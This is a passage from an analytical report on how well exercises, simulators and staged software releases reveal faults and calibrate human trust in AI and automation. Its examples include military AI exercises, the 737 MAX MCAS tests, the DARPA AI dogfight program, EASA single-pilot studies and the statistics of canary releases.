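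The organizers could have measured this with little extra work. They had evaluators who could tell valid plans from invalid ones, and they probably had many invalid plans from the weaker tools. They could have shown battle managers a mixture and counted how many of each kind the managers accepted. They could also have reported how many of the plans people finally chose with the AI's help were valid. A 97% score for the software alone doesn't measure either of these things.

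Most of the evidence about people's behavior comes from the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which held five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year. In four of them, a small number of students had access to a large language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports findings from surveys and the vendor's usage records. Chapa and Cantu were a faculty member and a graduate of the college, so they saw the exercises up close but were not independent evaluators.

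Students used the model mostly at the beginning, while analyzing the mission, and less as the plan took shape. Many were enthusiastic at first but became frustrated because they had little experience writing prompts. They also tended to ask each other instead of the model. Those who kept using it in later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence improved the answers, but students who were getting poor answers may have stopped using it.

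Students were also more willing to consult the model about subjects outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was more inclined to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. He expected it to be better at basic knowledge of another field than at advanced knowledge of his own. That is a reasonable expectation, but this pattern means students used the model most where they were least able to notice its mistakes. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties and often found the model's answers redundant.

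Chapa and Cantu recommend training, prepared prompts and fixed points at which planners must compare their work with the AI's. These changes would increase use, but it is less clear whether they would improve the plans, because the college never judged the tool by their quality. An expert who ignores the model's redundant answers may be relying on it the right amount. The comparisons would be more informative if they included deliberately planted errors.

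The exercises provide even less evidence about trust in combat. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, says nobody yet knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under the stress of combat. He wants the Army to run controlled experiments at its combat training centers. Researchers would vary fatigue, tempo or the way the AI presents its answers, and measure what soldiers do. For instance, a unit short of sleep could face the same AI errors as a rested one. But these experiments would not fully reproduce the stress of combat, because even exhausted soldiers at a training center know that the enemy is not trying to kill anyone.

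### The Army's new command network

The US Army has tried a larger system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in stages. The network brings intelligence, logistics and artillery data into shared applications, some of which use AI. The Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’* describes how the 4th Infantry Division would add the software and hardware over a series of exercises, most of them called Ivy Sting.

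The first exercise took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in September 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025), soldiers struck one target using the old artillery software, which entered service in 1995, and another using a trial version of its replacement. During preparations, a problem with how the old system counts days had delayed its users by more than two hours. The new software was working before the gun crews had finished digging their howitzer into position.

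This was a real advantage, because an artillery crew that stays in place for long may come under fire. But two targets are too few to compare reliability, and the new system did not have to choose among several weapons or pass data to them, as it would in a real battle. Officials said they wanted to validate the system without stressing it. Anduril, which leads the companies building NGC2, later publicized 26 live artillery missions at Fort Carson, a company figure quoted by Reuters. Even if the software had worked in all 26, its failure rate could still be about 11%.

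The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that no single criterion separated success from failure. He already considered the exercise a success because the division had fired two days earlier than planned. By the third Ivy Sting, the division had a clearer measure of its results. It met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). Ellis called the testing "massively successful" and said that one unfinished piece of software had not been due until January. The later deadline is a fair reason not to blame the programmers, but the objective was still unmet. With a gate written in advance, the division would know whether it could proceed after meeting 11 of 13 objectives, and which two it could miss.

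### A fault that the gun crews could not see

On September 5, 2025, ten days before the howitzer fired, an official in the office of the Army's chief information officer signed a memo criticizing the security of the NGC2 prototype. The Reuters journalist Stone quotes the memo as saying "we cannot control who sees what". The Army also could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The memo advised treating the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access.

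Such an intruder could read the division's plans while every artillery mission still worked, so the exercise, at least in its first form, was unsuited to finding this fault. The security reviewers found it by examining access controls, records and code. An opposing force with skilled hackers might have found some of the same weaknesses, but only if the organizers had let it attack the network.

The Army said it had since reduced the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Anduril told Reuters (2025) that the report described an outdated version, and Palantir, another supplier, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies are compatible with the memo, which concerned an early prototype and also covered applications from other companies.

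The memo also blamed the Army's procedures, describing a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted by ExecutiveGov. By August 2026, officials were describing a different routine. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that security teams scan new software continuously, that every application goes through code scans and technical reviews before operational use, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defenses alongside the exercises. Combining security work with field tests seems right, because each can find faults the other would miss. The public evidence that this has worked is mainly the Army's own statements.

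### Heat, jamming and more artillery fire

Project Convergence-Capstone 6 was the largest test of NGC2. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries took part, and the organizers evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit in ten days. The temperature reached 50.5 degrees Celsius, and lithium-ion batteries in drones and robots performed poorly in the heat. One drone reportedly malfunctioned in an early test. A Shadow drone kept its connection when the opposing force tried to jam it.

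These results show the value of realistic conditions. A battery test in a mild climate would have been easier to run but would have missed the problem. The head of a British trials group said that heavy jamming during the exercise also helped commanders find the limits of new systems and find ways to operate without reliable communications.

The evidence about the command network itself is weaker. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*, Ellis reports that the leader of one command post saw a 60% increase in the volume of artillery fire, and that each target took less than four minutes to process. He attributes much of the increase to better targeting and use of data, although he says the leader did not know the cause. These figures come from the division itself and do not show how many of the targets were correct. A network that processed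 wrong targets faster would also produce more fire.

Ellis described the system afterwards as "functional but not optimized". His division took it to an exercise in Indonesia, and the Army plans to use it again in the next Project Convergence. In an August headline, the Army called the network "ready to scale". Both descriptions may be true, but they would justify different decisions. A division with the developers nearby can work around faults that would stop an ordinary unit.

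### Giving several units the same input

Kreps proposes that commanders feed identical inputs to several units and compare how they respond, because two units can use the same AI differently. One may fire as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. After comparing the responses, commanders could correct the training or the written procedures. NATO officials have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, so allies could draw different conclusions from the same data.

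Exercise organizers would need to record an intelligence feed and replay it to each unit separately. Once units start to act, their situations diverge, and later differences between them may have nothing to do with how they use the AI.

The comparison is more useful if the organizers also know which recommendations are right. Suppose an AI labels 40 vehicles as hostile, and ten of the labels are seeded errors. Three units might respond like this:

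| Unit | Labels accepted, out of 40 | Right labels accepted, out of 30 | Wrong labels accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 27 (90%) | 9 (90%) |
| B | 22 | 20 (67%) | 2 (20%) |
| C | 22 | 16 (53%) | 6 (60%) |

Only Unit B distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. It still rejects a third of the right labels, which could be dangerous if those vehicles are about to attack. Units A and C accept wrong labels at least as readily as right ones. To a commander who sees only the second column, Unit A looks like the exception and B and C look consistent. Training every unit to accept 22 labels would make them all look consistent without making them any better at judging the AI.

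Kreps also wants standard rules, under which units could act immediately on a high-confidence identification but would need human review for a medium-confidence one and more information for a low-confidence one. These rules would reduce the differences between units, but if the AI were wrong with high confidence, all the units could make the same mistake. The same exercise could test for this by including some errors with high confidence scores.

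Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises commanders to decide in advance when and where units may use an AI decision aid. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal decisions pass an examination, that units renew their certification regularly, and that a designated officer record both software flaws and users' mistakes. The examination would offer little protection if it tested only knowledge of the controls, because a unit like C could pass it.

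### Patriot and Vincennes

Two older accidents show how training can prepare operators for the wrong situation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on general threats and given less attention to threats specific to Iraq and to recognizing false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry also found other causes, including a probable failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the battery's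 lack of a communications link that would have given it a wider picture.

Trusting the system was a reasonable habit against a mass missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But over Iraq in 2003, there were a few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Suppose there are ten missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, and the system mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. It will raise ten true alarms and two false ones, so one alarm in six is for a friendly aircraft. In a drill where every alarm is a real missile, an operator who always fires gets a perfect score and learns nothing about false alarms.

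In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. Kreps writes that investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed but that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. She links their mistakes to too little preparation for degraded conditions. The crew therefore needed practice in reading the system's information correctly under pressure, not only training to doubt it.

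### What anyone can tell from live use

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented American military AI to have moved from exercises to live use. It combines data from many sources and helps staff find and prioritize targets. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the system in August 2020 and that the test did not go especially well. By 2022, the system was central to the corps' targeting work. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licenses by early 2026.

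This history suggests that repeated trials can turn a disappointing tool into one that units want, so a failed first exercise was not a reason to abandon it. But wide use is weak evidence of accuracy. The best-known result is that 20 people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. This comparison measures labor and does not show how many targets either group got wrong. Some of the reduction may also be due to other technology that improved in those years.

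According to news reports and US military statements, AI tools helped sustain the rapid targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper said that processes that once took hours or days could take seconds with AI. There were also large gains in speed in the exercises, consistent with these public accounts. The accounts include no comparable figures on wrong recommendations or how often operators caught them.

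Another tool in that campaign seems to have had no rehearsal. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command says a small team put it together after realizing on the first day that its aircraft were in danger. The tool converts top-secret threat intelligence to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations in two or three seconds, which would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. People now supervise the process instead of carrying out each step.

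The general said that data indicated the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The claim is plausible, because a warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless. But Seck's article includes none of the data, and hostile fire had brought down two American aircraft by then. To estimate how many the tool saved, analysts would need to know which warnings changed an aircraft's route and how likely a hit would have been otherwise. They would also have to count false warnings and any secrets the tool disclosed by mistake, which a record of aircraft losses would not show.

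The American armed forces have published some of the faults they found in exercises, such as DASH-2's subtle planning errors and the batteries that performed poorly in the heat, but hardly anything about faults that first appeared in combat. Outsiders therefore cannot check Christianson and colleagues' claim that early use in training reveals a system's problems. The armed forces could keep the details of combat faults secret and still learn from them by replaying recorded inputs from Epic Fury in later exercises to crews who do not know the outcome. These replays would include cases in which the AI was wrong.

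## What do flight simulators show about automation and its pilots?

Much of what armed forces keep secret is public in civil aviation. Investigators publish detailed crash reports, so outsiders can compare a failure in service with what the manufacturer had tried in a simulator. Aviation also has the longest record of using simulators both to train crews and to test designs. Instructors have used ground trainers since before the Second World War, and engineers now use simulators to search for software failures, as they did with the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

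### Hours saved in the aircraft

Researchers have a simple measure of how well practice in a simulator carries over to flying:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (aircraft hours without simulator training − aircraft hours with it) / simulator hours

If students need ten hours in an aircraft to learn a maneuver, but only seven after five hours in a simulator, the ratio of flying hours saved to simulator hours is (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6. Each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying. A negative ratio would mean the simulator had taught habits the students had to unlearn.

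Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured this with beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside lessons in a small propeller aircraft. The table gives the averages for the 46 students who passed their final flight check.

| Trainer hours | Aircraft hours to pass | Aircraft hours saved | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only |
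|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, but the last four saved only about 40 minutes. An hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft $22, so an extra trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 0.73 hours of flying, which stopped happening between the fourth and fifth hours. A school that looked only at the average over all 11 hours, 0.68 flying hours saved per trainer hour, would miss that most of the savings came at the start.

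The ratio also depends on more than the type of trainer. In an earlier experiment at the same school, 11 hours in the same type of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, while in 1972 they saved about 7. The difference could easily be due to chance. But Povenmire and Roscoe noticed that in 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors enthusiastic, whereas by 1972 the trainers often broke down and the instructors had lost patience with them.

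A similar ratio for trust in AI would divide the number of live cases that rehearsal replaces by the number of cases rehearsed. Suppose doctors need 300 live cases before they can distinguish an AI dosing adviser's good advice from bad advice to an agreed standard, but only 270 if they first rehearse 50 cases. The ratio is (300 − 270)/50 = 0.6. The Imperial College simulation and the Air Force's planning experiments cannot provide these numbers because they did not follow participants into live work.

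Deciding when a doctor has reached the standard would also be harder. A flight examiner can ask a student to perform every maneuver on the list, but an examiner of doctors would need wrong recommendations to test them with. A good system rarely produces these, and nobody should plant them in the care of real patients. The final check would probably have to be another simulation, which would show whether skills transfer between simulations but not whether they transfer to live work.

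### The 737 MAX

Simulators can also mislead the people who design an aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have. MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not AI.

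Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. The software worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. When the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches.

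The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined how Boeing had assessed this design and published its findings in September 2019 in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and pilots had assessed that hazard in an engineering simulator. To create the hazard, the testers moved the stabilizer directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have. They did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor.

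On the accident flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS and made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall (a loss of lift). It also set off alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

| | Boeing's simulator tests | The two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the problem | Testers moved the stabilizer | The left sensor read about 20 or 59 degrees higher than the right |
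| Signs of the stabilizer's movement | Turning trim wheel, heavier controls, nose moving down | The same |
| Other warnings | None from a faulty sensor | Shaking column, airspeed and altitude alerts; on the Ethiopian flight, also a general caution alert |
| Pilots' response | Boeing assumed immediate and correct action | Varied, and neither crew kept control |

In line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize the unwanted movement, re-trim at once to relieve the heavier controls, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. That procedure includes cutting electric power to the stabilizer with two switches and then trimming by hand.

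The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered MCAS with the switches on the control wheel. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level. The data are consistent with the switches being on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

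A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight and landed safely. They countered several trim movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and left it off for the rest of the flight. Even this crew responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

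One crew's success in a more realistic simulator test would therefore have proved little. Even if a third of crews would lose control, there is about a 13% chance that all five crews in a test would recover.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS action as a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In 2016, after expanding MCAS to work at lower speeds, Boeing repeated the pilots' assessment in a simulator and kept the rating. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, quoted by AirInsight, this rating meant that Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis. An unrealistic test can therefore miss a problem and also make later checks seem unnecessary.

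Christianson and colleagues, who want militaries to put AI into training early, cite the MAX as a case of a company trusting software after testing had found problems. The simulator tests had another weakness, which was that Boeing considered unintended MCAS action but tested only the last step in the chain of events. In AI testing terms, the testers seeded an error in the system's output but also needed to inject a fault into its input. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested a dosing adviser only by putting wrong doses on its screen. If it disconnected a blood pressure sensor, the adviser might recommend a wrong dose while the monitor sounded an alarm and a nurse asked what was happening.

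In the MAX accidents, one bad sensor reading produced all the warnings together. The missing warnings look obvious in hindsight, and no manufacturer can simulate every combination of faults, since even 20 possible faults make 190 pairs. The NTSB therefore asked that manufacturers at least consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond to it correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for checking such assumptions. A joint FAA and industry study had said in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

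A better simulator test would not have removed every cause of the Lion Air Flight 610 crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators also found that the airline had not updated its manuals promptly, and recommended redesigning MCAS for a wider range of pilots. The NTSB did not judge the accident pilots' actions.

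Written instructions were not enough to prevent a second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later.

### Familiar and unexpected emergencies

The assumption that pilots will follow a memorized procedure is most plausible when the emergency looks as it did in training. NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested this in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They presented pilots in a simulator with the same abnormal events in two ways, as in routine training and unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in similar ways, but their responses to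 the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot.

Suppose 95% of pilots respond correctly to an emergency they expect, but only 70% do when it surprises them. A safety assessment based on routine training, where pilots know what is coming, would put the failure rate at 5% when the rate in service would be 30%. This error could occur even if the simulator reproduced the aircraft perfectly.

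Regulators require standardized checks, which are fair and easy to compare but also somewhat predictable. Less predictable and more varied simulator training seems to help pilots deal with surprises. The same is probably true for operators of AI. A session announced as practice with wrong recommendations could teach them what a wrong recommendation looks like, but it would be a poor test of whether they would notice one on an ordinary day.

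### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

AI has flown a fighter jet after years of practice in simulation. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as the first task because human pilots also have to master its basic maneuvers before moving on to more complicated missions. The original plan was to start with simulations, then move to small drones and finally to full-size aircraft.

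The simulation stage was a competition among eight teams. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and practice opponents that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built for it. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, others followed scripts, and the most advanced learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. The laboratory trained that program against varied opponents of similar skill so that it would keep improving and not just learn to beat one opponent.

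In the final in August 2020, an AI from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, as Johns Hopkins APL reported. If the two were equally good, the AI would win all five rounds only about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the AI was better than this pilot in this simulator. Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists several ways the simulation was simpler than real combat. The AI knew exactly where both aircraft were and what they were doing, and could use its precise control to exploit this. It also did not have to aim a gun, since it scored damage by keeping a narrow cone, 3,000 feet long, on its opponent. The pilot did not have to endure the forces of hard turns, which would have tired him in a real aircraft. Some of these simplifications favored the AI and others the pilot, and nobody could work out from the score what their net effect was or whether the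 AI would also win in the air.

DARPA then skipped the drones, which it said saved a year or more, and moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to run experimental flight software. AI programs flew it 12 times in December 2022, in tests that DARPA shared with the Air Force's research laboratory. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

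After the AI pilot moved from the simulator to a real aircraft, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team worked to build safety rules into the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. The public accounts do not separate corrections of simulator errors from new features and safety limits, so the 100,000 lines do not measure how wrong the simulator was.

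The team also increased the danger gradually. In 2023 the AI began with defensive maneuvers against an F-16 flown by a human, and only later flew head-on attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these dogfights, which is impressive for machine learning in control of a fighter. But even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, this record could not rule out a true intervention rate of up to about 13% of flights. The software also kept changing, which makes the record harder to interpret.

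Hefron declined to reveal the outcome of the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Outsiders therefore know that the AI could fly the real aircraft safely under supervision, but not whether it kept the 5–0 advantage it had in the simulator.

The flights also kept some of the simulator's simplifications. As of 2025, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face jamming-like conditions or uncooperative opponents. An AI that is given its opponent's position may do much worse when it must find the opponent with a radar that sometimes loses track. The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the X-62A, which would allow testers to check this.

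### Checking the simulator in flight

A later project measured the gap between simulation and flight more directly. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes an AI that learned to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions, then ran in a detailed F-16 simulator before flying on the X-62A. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School helped design the scenario and evaluated software that monitors whether the AI behaves in the air as it did in simulation.

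Such monitoring can reveal a mismatch before it causes an accident. If the AI usually turns within half a second of a warning in the simulator but takes a full second in flight, engineers know something is wrong even if the aircraft escapes. Lockheed Martin says that more than 100 test points showed "robust sim-to-real transfer", but it has not published how closely flight and simulation agreed, or how large a difference would have counted as a failure. Its engineers also used flight data to correct the AI within hours, so only flights after the last correction would be a fair test of the simulator.

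Engineers can also add a separate safeguard that does not depend on the simulator having covered every situation. In September 2024 the X-62A flew with software that keeps an aircraft within set safety limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. Such a hostile test is more informative than 14 ordinary flights, but it covers only the limits that the engineers wrote down, and a malfunctioning AI may push the aircraft toward those limits in different ways than a human pilot does.

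### Measuring the pilots' trust

DARPA's program aimed to develop a capable AI and to build pilots' trust in it. In future combat, the pilot would manage the wider battle while the AI handled the dogfight. To study whether pilots would accept this, researchers had Air Force test pilots fly in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. Cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physiological responses, which DARPA said gave clues about whether they trusted the AI.

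Unlike questionnaires, these sensors record continuously and do not interrupt the pilot. But their signals are ambiguous. A pilot's heart may race because of distrust of the AI, a hard turn or a difficult decision in the wider battle. A calm pilot may have good reason to trust the AI or may have stopped paying attention to it.

To learn whether the trust was calibrated, researchers would have to compare the pilot's reactions when the AI flew well and when it flew badly. They could make the AI lose track of its opponent in some simulated fights and record how soon the pilot looked up from the battle display or took over. The X-62A's safety pilots can't stand in for combat pilots in this test, because their job was to watch the AI and a combat pilot would have other things to do.

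DARPA's program had most of what it needed to measure whether pilots' trust in AI carries over from simulators to aircraft. It held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned flights in the X-62A later that year to calibrate pilots' trust. If the same pilots faced the same AI faults in both settings, researchers could see whether those who caught a fault in the simulator also caught it in the air. DARPA's announcement came before those flights and contains no results on trust.

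### One pilot in the cockpit

In Europe, simulator studies contributed to a decision not to go ahead with letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise. Manufacturers had proposed this for long flights, so that the other pilot could rest, with more automation to help the one flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

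Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew one scenario with a passenger who became increasingly ill and another in which two hydraulic systems failed. One pilot left the cockpit to "rest" and returned about two minutes after the other called for help. To allow for grogginess after sleep, the returning pilot was not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

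The returning pilot broke the rule by starting to help too early in five of the nine medical scenarios and six of the nine hydraulic ones. The experiment compared what pilots were supposed to do with what they did, which Boeing's tests had not done for MCAS. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the resting pilots had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they knew they were not groggy and had less reason to obey.

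The crews also made mistakes that a second pilot might have caught earlier. One pilot flying alone decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport, and realized this only when explaining the plan to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed because a second warning sounded. Three pilots in the hydraulic scenario rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10.

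Ratings were less helpful for judging how well pilots understood the situation, because people who have missed part of an emergency may not know what they missed. In the medical scenario, pilots who had been away rated their own awareness at a median of 49.6 out of 70 on their return, compared with 39.0 for those who had stayed.

Other pressures were missing from the simulator. Calling a resting captain back too early has no consequences in an experiment, but on a real flight it might annoy the captain or force the aircraft to land short of its destination. Some pilots said they would probably have waited longer before calling on a real flight. The crews also knew that something would interrupt the rest period, so the emergencies surprised them less than they would on a real night flight. Rutten and colleagues did not try to estimate the risk of an accident, because nine crews are far too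 few to do so.

A separate experiment in an A320 simulator found that grogginess had no effect on the crews' performance. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) still advised planning for it, because earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. This was the right advice, since the experiment tested only a few crews and the contrary evidence was stronger.

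The final report concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Besides grogginess, the main problems were detecting when a lone pilot was incapacitated and replacing the checks that two pilots make on each other. EASA accepted the conclusion and shifted its rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, believes the idea of flying airliners with one pilot has stalled for now.

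The simulator experiments were only part of the case against the concept. The researchers also used surveys, interviews and medical literature, and EASA says it had already expected that cockpits would have to change. Manufacturers had not provided details of the new systems they planned, so the research could not show that a future cockpit would fail. The concept was stopped for now because EASA required evidence that one pilot would be as safe as two. Experiments with nine crews could raise serious doubts about that, but could never have removed them. If the rule had been to proceed unless somebody proved the concept dangerous, the same experiments might not have stopped it.

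### Testing an assistant for pilots

Several pilots in the A350 study asked for a system that would recommend an airport based on the weather, the runway and any failures on board. Such a system could have warned the pilot who chose Lisbon, but if its weather data were out of date, it could also have recommended Lisbon. A tired pilot flying alone might have accepted that recommendation more readily than a colleague's.

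EASA wants proof that new cockpit technology helps in normal two-pilot flying before anyone uses the technology to justify a smaller crew. An airline could begin with a silent trial, in which an AI assistant records which airport it would have chosen whenever a crew diverts, and experts later compare its choices with the crew's. Diversions are uncommon, so the airline would also need to replay past ones or ask the assistant for a choice at regular points on ordinary flights.

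To find out whether pilots would notice the assistant's errors, the airline would need to introduce faults into the assistant's data in a simulator. In one run, the weather feed could stop updating before Lisbon airport closed, and air traffic control could announce the closure over the radio while the cabin crew called about a sick passenger. Some crews should fly the same scenario without the assistant, because the A350 study showed that a pilot can overlook a closed airport even without one.

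## What do staged software releases catch, and what do they miss?

A large online service can handle a million requests in a day, so its engineers can compare a new version of the software with the old one while both are in use. An airline, by contrast, might wait years for enough flight diversions to judge an AI assistant. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of requests, perhaps 1%, to the new version and compare the two versions' error rates, response times and other measurements. They raise the new version's share in steps until it handles every request, as long as it does no worse than the old one. If it does worse, they roll it back, sending all requests to the old version again.

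The old and new versions should run at the same time, with requests assigned to them at random. If the new version gets only night traffic or only the company's own staff, a difference in errors may come from the users rather than the software.

### How many requests it takes

Suppose the old version fails in 0.1% of requests, and engineers want to notice if the new one fails in 0.2%. The number of requests each version has to handle is about:

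n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two versions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the test's "power"). Each group needs about 23,500 requests, which would produce about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new. If the new version receives 1% of a million daily requests, it gets 10,000 a day, so the comparison takes a little over two days.

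Smaller or rarer changes take much longer to detect.

| Rise in the failure rate | Requests needed in each group | Time at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | A little over 2 days |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 8 days |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 days |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.6 million | More than 5 months |
| 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 23.5 million | More than 6 years |

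These figures assume that engineers check one measurement once, at the end. If they check every hour and roll back at the first significant difference, they will reject good versions far more than 5% of the time. If they watch 20 unrelated measurements, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is about 64%. Statisticians can correct for both problems, but the corrections require more requests.

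Hospitals have far fewer cases. A unit that makes 100 dosing decisions a day with a new adviser would need almost eight months to reach 23,500, and a similar unit would have to use the old adviser for comparison. A staged release in a few hospitals can still reveal misunderstandings and gross errors, but it will seldom detect a doubling in the rate of a rare error.

### What the comparison misses

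A comparison that lasts two days can find only harms that appear within two days. If a new version of an AI that reads scans misses a small tumor, the patient may feel well for a year, and by then every hospital may be using that version.

Staged releases also miss failures that engineers do not measure. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in a polite, prompt reply, it produces no error message, so ordinary monitoring records the reply as a success. More traffic does not help, because the data still does not show these replies as failures.

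Staged releases also usually miss rare catastrophes. If a fault causes a disaster once in ten million requests, 23,500 requests have about a 0.2% chance of including one. After full release, at a million requests a day, a disaster would occur about every ten days. By the rule of three, 23,500 requests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 7,800.

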